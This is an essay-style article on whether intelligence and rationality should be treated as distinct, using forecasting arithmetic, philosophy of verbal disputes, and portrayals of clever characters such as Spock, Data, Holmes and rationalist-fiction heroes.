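# Intelligence and rationality: whether to keep the two concepts apart in fiction and in discussions of AI

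## What do "intelligence" and "rationality" mean?

"Intelligence" and "rationality" are both words for thinking well. "Intelligence" usually refers to an ability, such as how quickly someone learns or how hard a problem they can solve. "Rationality" usually refers to how well someone's beliefs fit the evidence and how well their actions serve their aims. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers use the two words differently. Most of the confusion concerns a narrower idea that either word can cover, which is skill at predicting what will happen and choosing what serves one's goals. This causes problems for novelists who want a clever character to come across as clever, and for people who argue about what very capable AI systems would do, because readers have to guess which ability "intelligent" refers to.

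### Intelligence in everyday speech and in psychology

In ordinary speech, an intelligent person may be someone who knows a lot, thinks fast, scores well on tests, or tends to achieve their goals. People usually use one word for all of these because they often go together, but sometimes they don't. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Uncommon Sense*, describes people who get good grades and often succeed at work, yet hold irrational beliefs and do a lot of foolish things.

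According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, one verbal definition of intelligence has wide though not unanimous support among psychologists. It comes from the editorial *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, and that is not "merely book learning". Read literally, this definition covers a good deal of skill at prediction and choice, because it includes planning.

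Intelligence tests measure something narrower than that. Psychologists call it cognitive ability, and often summarise it as *g*, the general factor. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as spatial puzzles and memory tests. Charles Spearman reported this pattern of positive correlations more than a century ago. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, extracts from the scores a single dimension, *g*, that accounts for much of what they share. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. A person's standing on *g* depends little on which tests are used. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that the *g* factors from two different and diverse sets of tests correlate highly.

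Nobody has settled what causes the correlations. The most common view is that *g* is a real property of minds that drives performance on all the tests. Another is that it only summarises scores that correlate for other reasons. The difference matters for rationality because, if *g* is a general mechanism behind all thinking, we would expect it to affect people's forecasts and decisions too, whereas a summary need not extend beyond the tests that went into it. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) points out that the items on standard intelligence tests look nothing like measures of decision making, even though many definitions of intelligence mention adaptive decisions. The paper grants that few cognitive processes are independent of *g*, so the tests might capture good judgement indirectly, but only data could show how far they do.

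### Rationality, and whether goals can be irrational

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals well, given one's beliefs. Stanovich and West define both along these lines. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, an article from Stanovich's research programme, uses stricter wording, under which rational beliefs must be true and rational actions must be the best means to the goal. That seems too strict, because whether someone is rational would then depend on luck. Someone who thinks a fair die will probably not show a six has made no mistake in reasoning, even if it does.

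Decision theorists often take an "axiomatic" approach to rationality, which tests whether a person's preferences are consistent, whatever those preferences are. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea fails the test, because no ranking of the three drinks fits all three preferences. Passing shows fairly little, though, since a person can be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

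Instrumental rationality also takes an agent's final goals as given. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone may work overtime to earn money for a boat because they love sailing. Sailing is their final goal, and instrumental rationality covers the overtime and the boat. Substantive rationality is a more demanding notion, under which some final goals are themselves irrational. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, and he might plan for this flawlessly. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but he avoids the word "rationality" for planning skill because some philosophers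 include this extra demand in its meaning.

Stanovich sometimes moves towards the demanding notion. His Project Syndicate column *Rationality versus Intelligence* counts adopting appropriate goals as a rational capacity, along with acting suitably and believing what the evidence supports. We can fault the man who ignores Tuesdays only if the definition includes appropriate goals, since otherwise he just has an unusual taste.

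### Ada and Ben

Two invented people, Ada and Ben, forecast whether deliveries will arrive on the promised day, which happens 60% of the time. Ada solves puzzles fast and would do very well on an intelligence test, while Ben is slower. Ada gives a 95% chance every time, and Ben gives 60%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ben is well calibrated and Ada is badly overconfident. The Brier score turns such errors into a number. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The expected scores are:

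- Ada: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0015 + 0.361 = 0.3625
- Ben: 0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Ada beats Ben on most individual events, because most deliveries arrive on time. But her misses lower her score so much that she still finishes behind him, and behind anyone who always says 50%.

If events happen with frequency *p* and a forecaster always says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is 0.24 for both Ada and Ben, and neither can reduce it while giving every delivery the same probability. The second term, which measures miscalibration, accounts for the difference between their scores. It is 0.35², or 0.1225, for Ada and zero for Ben. This term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe.

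Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score so that weather forecasters would not be tempted to "hedge" or play the system. (His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives Ada 0.725 and Ben 0.48, double the modern values.) Real forecasters can look rather like Ada. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell on only half the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more.

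Somebody offers Ada and Ben a bet that costs 70 and pays 100 if a delivery arrives on time. Ada puts the probability of that at 0.95, so she expects to gain 0.95 × 100 − 70 = 25 and accepts. The true probability is 0.6, which makes the expected result 0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10, and Ben declines.

Ada's mistake lies in her belief. If she cares only about the money and really is 95% sure, accepting the bet is the correct choice, and refusing would have been a failure of instrumental rationality. She loses by reasoning correctly from a mistaken belief. Somebody else might make the opposite mistake, believing 60% like Ben but taking the bet anyway on a whim. Skill at prediction and choice requires getting both the belief and the decision right.

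Ben is not a great forecaster either. Suppose he learned to divide the deliveries into a half that arrive on time 90% of the time and a half that do so 30% of the time. He would be no better calibrated, but his expected score would improve from 0.24 to 0.15, and he could take the bet on the reliable half and gain an average of 20 each time. Brier made the same point about rain, noting that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is not sufficient and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. Telling the deliveries apart takes knowledge and probably some of Ada's quickness. So cognitive ability may well help with prediction, even though Ada has plenty of it and predicts badly.

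### Thought as a search

Ada's puzzles and Ben's forecasts can both be described as "cognitive optimisation". Optimisation is a search among options for one that scores well by some standard, and cognitive optimisation is thought viewed as a search of this kind, for beliefs and actions. The word "cognitive" is needed because some optimisation involves no thinking, and natural selection is the usual example. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls trying to write a science-fiction story about a stranger example, a purely physical effect that brought about particular outcomes with no mind behind it.

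When a person solves a puzzle, the options are the possible answers and the standard is the answer key. Someone with high cognitive ability considers more options in the time allowed, or starts with better ones. When a person forms beliefs, the options are degrees of confidence, and the standard could be the Brier score. When a person chooses actions, the standard is how well the likely results serve their final goals.

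Described like this, intelligence and rationality seem to differ only in how much of the problem someone else has already set up. An intelligence test supplies the question, the standard for judging answers and usually the time limit. Outside the test, a person has to notice that there is a question, decide how long to think about it, and work out how confident to be. Ada is very good at searching for answers to a problem someone gives her, but she never thinks to ask how sure she should be. One could call that a gap in her intelligence or a separate failing. Researchers who define intelligence formally, as success across a wide range of tasks, tend to call it a gap in intelligence.

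### Is the disagreement only about words?

Stanovich and West use "rationality" to mean skill at prediction and choice, and say that intelligence tests don't measure it. Bostrom calls this skill "intelligence", which he explains as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and equates with instrumental rationality. The remark "Ada is intelligent but bad at judging and choosing" is therefore ordinary in Stanovich's vocabulary but very odd in Bostrom's.

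Bostrom may not always use "intelligence" in the same sense, either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* distinguishes three senses in his book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and the planning skill just quoted.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell whether a disagreement like this is substantive. Roughly, a dispute is verbal when people seem to disagree about the world but do so only because they disagree about what a word means. In his opening example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man has gone round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so they disagree only about what "gone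 round" means.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence, in the vocabulary they have left, on which they still disagree and which was part of what they were arguing about. If they find one, the dispute has some substance, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. When the argument is over what some X is, he suggests replacing X with two numbered terms, one for each definition, and asking whether the parties disagree about either. (The test can fail when a language has no other words for the matter, but percentages and sums of money are enough to tell the whole story of Ada and Ben.)

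Let intelligence₁ be what IQ tests measure, and intelligence₂ be skill at prediction and choice. Stanovich and West hold that people can have a lot of intelligence₁ and much less intelligence₂. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this, so the dispute between these writers looks verbal. Bostrom's paper isn't about IQ tests, and he allows that an extremely intelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

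Chalmers stresses, however, that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so a sentence that starts a verbal dispute between some people can start a real one between others. An employer might hire on test scores because he believes that high scorers make sound decisions. He and Stanovich would still disagree about how Ada is likely to do with her bets, even if neither could use the words "intelligence" or "rationality".

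The question of whether to keep intelligence and rationality apart therefore contains three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Definitions and imaginable cases can settle whether the two concepts differ. If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, Ada's case is enough to show that they do, because there is no contradiction in describing her. If it means what Bostrom means, intelligence differs little from instrumental rationality, though it is still distinct from substantive rationality.

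Intelligence and rationality can be different concepts even if the traits they describe usually occur together. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" mean different things, yet they apply to largely the same animals. Since Ada is made up, she is no evidence about how many people resemble her. How closely the two traits go together will be a matter of degree, and it could easily differ between people and AI systems, which come about in such a different way.

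Whether to name the two traits separately is a question about words, but it isn't trivial. Chalmers observes that people who agree on all the facts about Pluto may still disagree about whether astronomical terms should follow scientific usefulness or tradition. He also notes that some words, such as "torture", carry a judgement, so it matters in practice what people apply them to. "Intelligent" carries a milder judgement, since psychologists and the public alike take a high test score as a mark of good thinking. Stanovich and West argue that fusing the two concepts serves no scientific purpose, but a novelist or a writer on AI may have other purposes. The value of a second word also depends largely on how closely the two traits are correlated. If test scores tracked calibration and sensible betting almost perfectly, a second word would seldom tell a reader anything new. The looser the correlation,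 the more a writer leaves out by calling Ada intelligent without describing her rationality, which is what anyone lending her money would most want to know about.

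## How do popular stories show that a character is intelligent?

Films, television series and novels mostly show that a character is intelligent by giving them an impressive ability or a lot of knowledge. The character might beat a chess champion or do long sums in their head. Ada, who solves puzzles quickly but loses money on her bets, would look brilliant on screen, while Ben would look rather ordinary.

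### Chess, equations and a cold manner

Writers use a fairly small set of signs to show that a character is clever. The character plays chess, fills a board with equations, remembers everything they have read, talks faster than everyone else, builds gadgets, or stays cold while others panic. An audience recognises these signs within seconds, without having to follow the chess or the equations. Good judgement takes much longer to show, because the audience has to compare the character's forecasts with what happens, and a single success may be luck.

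Winning at chess shows that a character can search many moves ahead in a game with fixed rules and a fully visible board, but not that they would notice a business partner about to cheat them. Equations show mathematical knowledge, though someone can solve an equation correctly after starting from a false assumption. A perfect memory shows what a character has read, but not how they interpret it. Fast talk shows speed rather than accuracy. A home-made gadget is better evidence because it has to work, though the decision to build it may still be foolish. A cold manner shows no ability, and at most suggests that panic won't spoil the character's decisions.

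These signs are still somewhat useful, because quickness and knowledge both help with prediction. But a writer who uses only these signs has only described a character like Ada.

The word "intelligent" may also impress audiences by itself, because it is a compliment. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and traces how people have used it to justify power. In Plato's *Republic*, the ideal ruler has a good memory, learns quickly and is a friend of truth. Television still uses good memory and quick learning as signs of a clever character, whereas being a friend of truth is closer to epistemic rationality. Aristotle argued that people with more reason should rule those with less, which for him meant that masters should rule slaves and men should rule women. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave writes,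 Europeans valued piety above mental aptitude, and rulers justified their power by appealing to God or inheritance. That began to change in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talent to replace birth as the basis for power, and colonisers wanted a justification for conquest.

The word "intelligence" was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century. It spread with eugenics, the movement for selective human breeding that Francis Galton named, and then with IQ tests. Alfred Binet designed the first modern test in 1905 to find children who needed special education. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way to rank people, and tested 1.75 million US Army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham, one of these psychologists, used the results to rank races in a 1923 book, but later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference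 was baseless.

The history of the word "intelligence" suggests why calling a character intelligent gives them so much authority, since people have often treated a high place on a single scale of mind as a reason to obey someone. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and a word's history can't show whether a test measures something real. The idea that intelligence matters more than anything else is also fairly recent. According to Cave, people in the eighteenth century put industriousness and frugality first, and even Galton thought great achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability. Cave contrasts this with a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, which credits human intelligence with everything civilisation has to offer. That claim is plausible only if "intelligence" covers much more than a chess player's gifts.

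### The Straw Vulcan

Spock, the half-Vulcan science officer in the science-fiction series *Star Trek*, has many of these signs at once. His father's people, the Vulcans, try to live by logic and suppress their emotions. *Communicating rationality to the public* transcribes "The Straw Vulcan", a 2011 talk by the writer Julia Galef about characters like him. She took the term from TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of the conventions of fiction. A straw man is a weak version of an opponent's view, made up because it is easy to refute, and a Straw Vulcan is likewise a weak version of a rational person. Writers present him as the logical one and then have him fail so that someone with more passion or instinct, usually Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, can succeed.

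Galef objects that a really rational character should do far better than everyone else. She uses "rationality" to cover both epistemic and instrumental rationality, and finds five mistakes in how these stories portray it.

Spock expects other people to be rational. In "The Galileo Seven" (1967), he and a small crew crash-land on a planet whose inhabitants may be hostile. He decides to display the crew's superior weapons, reasoning that the aliens will see they are outmatched and flee. Instead, they get angry and attack. Spock calls this "most illogical" and says he isn't responsible for their unpredictability. McCoy, the ship's doctor, replies that anyone with feeling could have predicted it. McCoy blames logic, but Galef blames Spock's failure to learn from experience. He had plenty of evidence that others don't behave like ideal reasoners, but he ignored it, so both his prediction and his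 plan failed. *Why Spock Is Not Rational* adds that it isn't logical to expect illogical beings to act logically.

Straw Vulcans also refuse to decide until they have all the information. In "The Immunity Syndrome", the crew are falling ill and a huge black shape has appeared on the ship's screen. Kirk asks Spock what it is, and Spock says he has no analysis because the information is insufficient. Galef replies that information has a cost, in time, money or danger, and that a rational person weighs this against what they expect to gain from it. Suppose Kirk has a 60% chance of picking the right escape route now, and a scan would raise this to 80%. If the ship has a 10% chance of being lost during the scan, waiting gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and he should wait. If the chance of losing the ship is 30%, waiting gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and he should go at once. (In fairness to Spock, "I don't know"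 is a respectable answer from an adviser. A rough probability would have helped Kirk more, though.)

Distrust of intuition is another of the five. When Kirk beats him at three-dimensional chess, Spock remarks that Kirk's illogical approach has its advantages on occasion. Galef says that no sensible definition could make a winning approach to chess illogical. A bad approach can win a single game by luck, but over many games she is surely right. Intuition is often the better method for someone with a lot of relevant experience and little time. Chess masters can glance at a board and see a checkmate three moves away because they have played thousands of games. Deliberate reasoning does better in new situations, where past patterns are a poor guide. So a rational person chooses between the methods according to the problem, and Spock is wrong to count only deliberate reasoning as rational.

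Galef gives the most time to the idea that rational people have no emotions, because she thinks it is partly true. Anger and anxiety do distort judgement, and she cites research in which anxious people overestimated risks. But someone who didn't care about any outcome would have no goals, and so nothing to use their reasoning for. She also describes patients of Antonio Damasio whose brain injuries had damaged their emotional reactions to their own thoughts. They did as well as before on tests of language, perception and probabilistic reasoning, yet their jobs and relationships fell apart. When Damasio offered one patient a pen or a wallet, the man took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, then later left a message asking to swap it for the pen.

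A story about one patient can't show how much emotion ordinary decisions require, but it is some evidence against the view that removing emotion would leave judgement intact. *Spock and the Myth of Emotion Versus Logic* (2019) makes a similar case, drawing on the work of the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Paul Ekman, who hold that emotions organise rational thinking more than they disrupt it. Galef adds that emotions can be irrational when they rest on a false belief. For example, a woman may be furious with her husband for not asking about an important presentation when she never told him it was important.

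The remaining mistake is to value only things one can count, such as money or efficiency. When Spock finds that Kirk, whom he believed dead, is alive, he smiles broadly and then explains the smile as relief that Starfleet hasn't lost a "highly proficient captain". Galef points out that proficiency and efficiency matter only because of what they lead to, such as one's friends being alive. Spock has mistaken a means for an end, or at least thinks it more respectable to talk as if he had.

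Some fans think the term "Straw Vulcan" is unfair to Vulcans. *On Straw Vulcan Rationality*, a half-joking essay, argues that Spock is a bad example of his culture because he is insecure about being half human and overdoes the logic, whereas properly trained Vulcans understand and have mastered their emotions. People replying to it mention full-blooded Vulcans who behave much as he does. This dispute doesn't affect Galef's argument, which is about what audiences take rationality to be. Her evidence is examples she came across, including a headline that called Google "too rational" because its engineers had misjudged what customers wanted, and a friend who was trying to be "less rational", by which she meant enjoying life more. These examples show that people do use the word this way, but not how common the usage is. Galef doesn't claim to know whether television created the idea or borrowed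 it.

### Spock's record as a forecaster

For her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Galef checked how often Spock is right. She searched all the *Star Trek* episode and film transcripts she could find for words such as "odds", "probability", "chance" and "definitely", then listed every prediction he made that came true or failed. Marginal Revolution's *How rational was Spock?* (2021) reports that events Spock calls "impossible" happen 83% of the time. Overall, the more confident he is that something will happen, the less likely it is to happen. Quillette's *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a review of the book, reports that he is wrong more often than not.

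This is terrible calibration. If "impossible" means a probability of zero, Spock's Brier score on these events is 0.83, far worse than Ada's 0.3625. Treating every "impossible" event as certain would score much better, at 0.17. Galef describes perfect calibration as an ideal that nobody reaches, but Spock would score worse than even someone who always says 50%. The exact percentage matters less than the direction, because five wrong predictions out of six would be enough to produce it.

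Spock likes to give very exact odds. Scholars Online's *Mr. Spock, Pseudo-scientist* objects that odds measure ignorance, and that science works by refining tentative generalisations as evidence comes in. Spock would need experience of millions of similar cases to tell a 2.41% chance from a 2.42% chance, but he is usually facing something that nobody has met before. The decimal places show the audience that he is good at arithmetic. His talk of logic similarly signals intelligence. The philosopher Colin McGinn notes in *Spock Logic* that Spock never mentions logic as something that people study and discuss.

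*In Defence of Spock*, which its author labels tongue-in-cheek, argues that one can't judge a forecaster from a television series, because Spock's correct predictions would make dull television and so be left out. The essay calls this Berkson's paradox, a correlation that appears only because of how someone selected the cases. Suppose Spock calls 1,000 things impossible during his career and is wrong about ten of them. If the episodes include all ten mistakes and only two of the 990 successes, viewers will see him fail ten times out of twelve, or 83% of the time.

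One reply to the essay is that the predictions shown on screen matter most. Someone who correctly predicts 365 sunrises but gets one asteroid impact wrong is a bad forecaster, however high their percentage of correct predictions. Another reply points out that Kirk keeps overruling Spock's most confident estimates, which suggests that Kirk doesn't trust them.

But the writers chose both Spock's forecasts and the outcomes, and they often had a reason to make the two disagree, because an escape is more exciting if the cleverest person on board has just called it impossible. The format also encourages wrong forecasts. In the original series and most of the later ones, the senior officer asks for opinions and an argument follows. The researcher John NA Brown sees these arguments as a model of scientific thinking by a team, and in an argument somebody usually has to be wrong. So Galef's count can't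 measure a real mind's skill, but it does measure what the audience sees, which is a man who gets the important predictions wrong and still keeps his reputation for intelligence.

### Brilliant machines that don't understand people

One reply to *On Straw Vulcan Rationality* jokes that a Vulcan is mostly safe in any episode that also features Data, an android officer in a later *Star Trek* series, because Data is an even easier target. Data says he has absorbed every treatise and textbook on poker, but he is astonished to find that players bluff. Contributors to TV Tropes ask what kind of poker textbook doesn't discuss bluffing. The scene works only if Data missed a large part of what he read. He could plausibly have known all about bluffing and still been unable to spot it at the table, which would have shown an interesting gap between knowledge and skill. In another episode, his colleague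 Troi beats him at chess and explains that the game takes intuition as well as logic. Human masters do rely on intuition, but a person who relied on it against a real chess computer would lose quickly.

Other fictional machines break down when they meet a paradox. In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), Kirk tells an android that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says that he is lying. If the statement is true then it is false, and if it is false then it seems to be true, and the android stops working as it tries to resolve this. A person would give up on the puzzle and move on. The android can follow the logic, but it can't decide that a question isn't worth any more of its time. This is the same failure as waiting for complete information when the ship is in danger.

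These scenes are about how machines think, but stories about AI are often more concerned with what machines would do for people or to them. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| much longer lives | losing one's identity |
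| a life free of work | becoming redundant |
| machines that fulfil one's desires | people no longer needing each other |
| power over others | machines turning against us |

Control links the two sides of each pair. For example, power over others is attractive as long as the machines obey, but if they stop obeying, the result is an uprising. None of the eight categories depends on whether the machine forecasts well or chooses sensibly. A robot army must be powerful to be frightening, but its plan can still be foolish. The categories therefore don't show how common naive machines like Data are, which the survey was not meant to measure.

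Cave and Dihal also argue that such imaginings can influence how people develop and regulate AI, however far they are from the real technology. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a follow-up survey, asked the public about eight claims based on these hopes and fears. It defined AI as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as decision-making, speech recognition and translation. Someone who took this definition at face value would have little reason to think that a machine could translate very well but make bad decisions.

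### The idiot plot and the idiot ball

Data's surprise at the poker table also resembles a fault that science-fiction critics noticed long ago. Knight's collection of criticism, *In Search of Wonder* (1967), uses the term "idiot plot" for a plot that keeps moving only because everybody in it is an idiot. Knight thinks his friend James Blish, another science-fiction writer, invented the term.

Knight's example is *Kinsmen of the Dragon*, a novel by Stanley Mullen. Its villain, Franchard, is telepathic and clairvoyant, yet he has the hero, Joyce, tortured for information Joyce doesn't have. When somebody silently hands Joyce a small bottle in the dark, he drinks it. Later Joyce and his allies take a submarine into another world without asking how they will get home. There Joyce meets a man who mentions that he has travelled between the worlds, but by Knight's count, Joyce doesn't ask him the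 way back until fourteen pages later. Franchard's powers are more impressive than anything Spock can do, but they don't make him behave any less stupidly.

The novelist Patricia Wrede adds that the term applies only when the characters aren't supposed to be idiots, so it doesn't cover comedies about fools.

The "idiot ball" is a related term for a lapse by one character. Television fans say that a normally sensible character is carrying the idiot ball when they make a stupid mistake because the plot would stop if they didn't. Another character may carry it the following week. The story blames a Straw Vulcan's mistakes on his logic, but it gives no such excuse for the character with the idiot ball. Spock's show of force in "The Galileo Seven" is arguably an example of both, since he has worked among emotional humans for years and shouldn't need McCoy to tell him that frightened creatures may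 fight.

Writers have a practical reason to prefer signs of cleverness to good decisions. A chess trophy or a photographic memory doesn't disrupt the plot, whereas a detective who asks the right question in the first ten minutes may end the film too soon. Writers can therefore easily present a character as a genius but have them make foolish decisions when the plot requires it.

Complaints about idiot plots show that at least some readers judge characters by their choices as well as their talents. But Wrede exempts from this criticism characters, such as children, who are realistically doing their best with the information and experience they have. A character can therefore make a disastrous mistake without seeming stupid, if the audience can see what the character knew at the time and why the choice looked sensible.

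## How can a writer show a character reasoning well?

A writer can show a character's good judgement by writing out the reasoning behind a decision, so that readers can judge the decision before they find out how it turned out. Yudkowsky argued in *Rationalist Fiction* (2009) that Sherlock Holmes is a poor model, even though fictional detectives usually explain how they solved the case.

### Sherlock Holmes and Gilbert Gosseyn

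Yudkowsky complains that nothing in the Holmes stories would let readers do what Holmes does. Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic, then follows them through long chains of deduction that always turn out correct, so Yudkowsky calls him a "mutant superhero".

He prefers Gilbert Gosseyn, the hero of A. E. van Vogt's Null-A novels. In these books, people gain extraordinary powers by studying General Semantics, a real system of thought that Alfred Korzybski invented. Yudkowsky doesn't defend that premise, and he admits that van Vogt had flaws as a writer, but he admires how the novels portray reasoning:

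- Gosseyn wasn't born with his skill. He learned techniques that other people in his society also use.
- Van Vogt tells readers what some of the principles are. One is "the map is not the territory", meaning that a description of a thing is not the thing itself.
- Readers are with Gosseyn when he uses the principles, for instance when he notices that one name refers to two different things. (Chalmers's numbered terms for disputed words do the same job.) They don't have to wait for a triumphant explanation afterwards.

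It matters that Gosseyn learned his skill, because anyone can learn to ask how sure they should be. Ada never asks this, and nobody can become as quick as she is just by deciding to.

Few books meet this standard. The only other one Yudkowsky could name was Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*, though he thought several more, such as Greg Egan's *Distress*, gave readers a powerful experience of reasoning. The standard is hard to meet because a writer has to know an interesting technique in order to show one.

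Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defended Holmes. One pointed out that he typically astonishes a client with a deduction about some small detail, explains it, and later solves the mystery by the same type of inference. The explanation gives readers a template, and the text contains the facts they need for the second deduction. Holmes himself credits observation, which people can practise. Another commenter quoted Wikipedia's claim that Holmes inspired forensic science, whose techniques were mostly at an early stage when Arthur Conan Doyle wrote about them.

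These points are fair, but other commenters doubted that the template works. One said that most of the early stories are impossible to solve, and that Conan Doyle later had Watson, the narrator, apologise for having been unfair. Another remembered Watson describing odd round jewellery with square holes, from which Holmes deduced a recent trip to China. The jewellery was made of Chinese coins, which the commenter would have recognised by sight but not from Watson's description. Even then, the trip was partly a lucky guess, since a friend could have brought the coins back as a present. A third commenter had learned to predict Conan Doyle's plots rather than how criminals behave, and found it easier to trust Watson's first impressions of people, because anyone he finds shifty is always guilty of something.

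Holmes's best-known principle is also shaky. He says that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth. One commenter replied that whatever remains is often less probable than a mistake in ruling out the rest. Suppose exactly one of ten suspects is guilty, and there is a 1% chance that it is the tenth. Holmes checks the other nine. His checks always clear the innocent, but they clear a guilty person 5% of the time. If he clears all nine, the probability that the tenth did it rises to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Holmes would accuse the tenth suspect and be wrong about five times out of six. Carl Shulman, another commenter, added that the true explanation may be one that nobody considered.

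### One scene in three versions

Suppose that five guests at an inn wake up with headaches and nausea, and the innkeeper sends for a doctor called Mara.

In the laziest version, the innkeeper tells everyone that Mara went to university at thirteen and plays blindfold chess. Mara examines the guests and says that the stove is leaking fumes, and they recover. Apart from the innkeeper's description, nothing in the scene distinguishes her from any other competent doctor.

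A writer who prefers unexplained insight might have Mara glance at a curtain, run downstairs and pull a dead bird out of the chimney. Afterwards she says she saw soot on the curtain. This is more exciting than showing her reasoning, and at least Mara does something clever. But soot on a curtain could have many other causes, and readers never learn why she dismissed them.

The writer could instead let readers follow Mara's thinking. She considers three causes, and gives a 50% chance to last night's oysters, 30% to the well water and 20% to fumes from the stove. She opens the windows first. Fumes are the least likely of the three, but they could kill someone within the hour, and opening a window is quick and harmless. The innkeeper, who chose the oysters himself, bets her a coin at even odds that they were fine, and she accepts because the bet is fair by her own estimate.

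Then she asks where the sick guests slept, and learns that all five had rooms above the stove. She thinks there would be an 80% chance of this pattern if fumes were to blame, but only 5% if it was the oysters or the water. To revise her beliefs, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the pattern:

- oysters: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- water: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
- fumes: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

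These add up to 0.2. Dividing each by that total gives 12.5% for the oysters, 7.5% for the water and 80% for the fumes. This procedure is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence. Mara tells the innkeeper that she will probably owe him a coin, and goes to look at the chimney.

Readers can argue with this Mara. If the five guests were travelling together and had shared a plate of oysters, for example, 5% is too low and she should have asked who ate what. Readers can also distinguish her belief from her choice, because she guards against fumes while still thinking the oysters are the likeliest cause. If the oysters were to blame, which she still thinks has a one in eight chance, she would have been wrong but not foolish.

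Most novelists would leave out the arithmetic, and the scene would still work. Percentages can be decoration, like Spock's decimal places, but Mara's are useful because they change when she learns something and because she acts on them.

Springhole's *On Writing & Roleplaying Smart Characters*, a guide for hobbyists, similarly recommends that clever characters weigh risks against rewards and adjust their plans accordingly. It also notes that fiction often shows them racing through complicated problems, when it would be more realistic for them to find a way to avoid most of the hard work. Mara finds such a shortcut when she asks about the bedrooms before testing the well.

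### Levels of intelligence, and two genres

Yudkowsky later turned his advice into a longer guide, a series of Tumblr posts that katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* announced as recently finished. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), a critical but fairly sympathetic blog post, summarises the guide's main rules.

The guide sorts intelligent characters into levels. A level-1 character behaves like a person with an inner life, and so acts in their own interest unless they have a lasting reason not to. Even minor characters should meet this minimum. The innkeeper meets it when he defends his oysters, because he has a business to protect, but a character carrying the idiot ball doesn't. A level-2 character is cleverer, and the writer has to show this by putting more thought into how the character thinks and behaves, not by adding technical babble or a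 bow tie.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, a character has to pursue their own goals sensibly before they can be clever in any more impressive way. This takes a modest amount of instrumental rationality and not much cognitive ability. Popular stories often reverse the order. They first show that a character is intelligent, with a chess trophy for example, and add sensible behaviour if the plot allows it.

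The summary also has rules about fairness. Writers should introduce tools and the laws of their world before the plot depends on them, and take readers through the reasoning behind a main character's important decisions.

Similar rules define the genre of rational fiction. Fanlore's *Rational Fic* lists the criteria of r/rational, a Reddit community for the genre's fans. The characters solve problems by creatively using what they know and have. The story makes the reasons for their decisions clear, the climax contains an intelligent solution, and the world follows known and consistent rules. Rationalist fiction is the part of the genre that also focuses on how characters think or try to reason better. Many fans believe it should teach readers to reason better too.

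Fans often mention Andy Weir's novel *The Martian* as rational fiction. Its stranded astronaut survives by solving one practical problem after another, but he spends little time examining his own habits of thought.

Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015) is rationalist fiction. An Oxford professor has brought Harry up on science, and when Harry gets to the school of magic he starts running experiments on spells. The story encouraged other writers to try the same with other fictional worlds. In *Luminosity*, a retelling of the vampire romance *Twilight*, much of the story is about what the heroine wants and how to get it with what she has, which is close to a definition of instrumental rationality. *Rationalist fiction brainstorming funtimes*, a discussion among fans, cites *Luminosity* as an example of a character modelling a skill for the reader. The same discussion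 notes that many of the most memorable moments in *Methods of Rationality* are about biases to avoid, and fewer show good reasoning. Mistakes are probably easier to dramatise because something visibly goes wrong.

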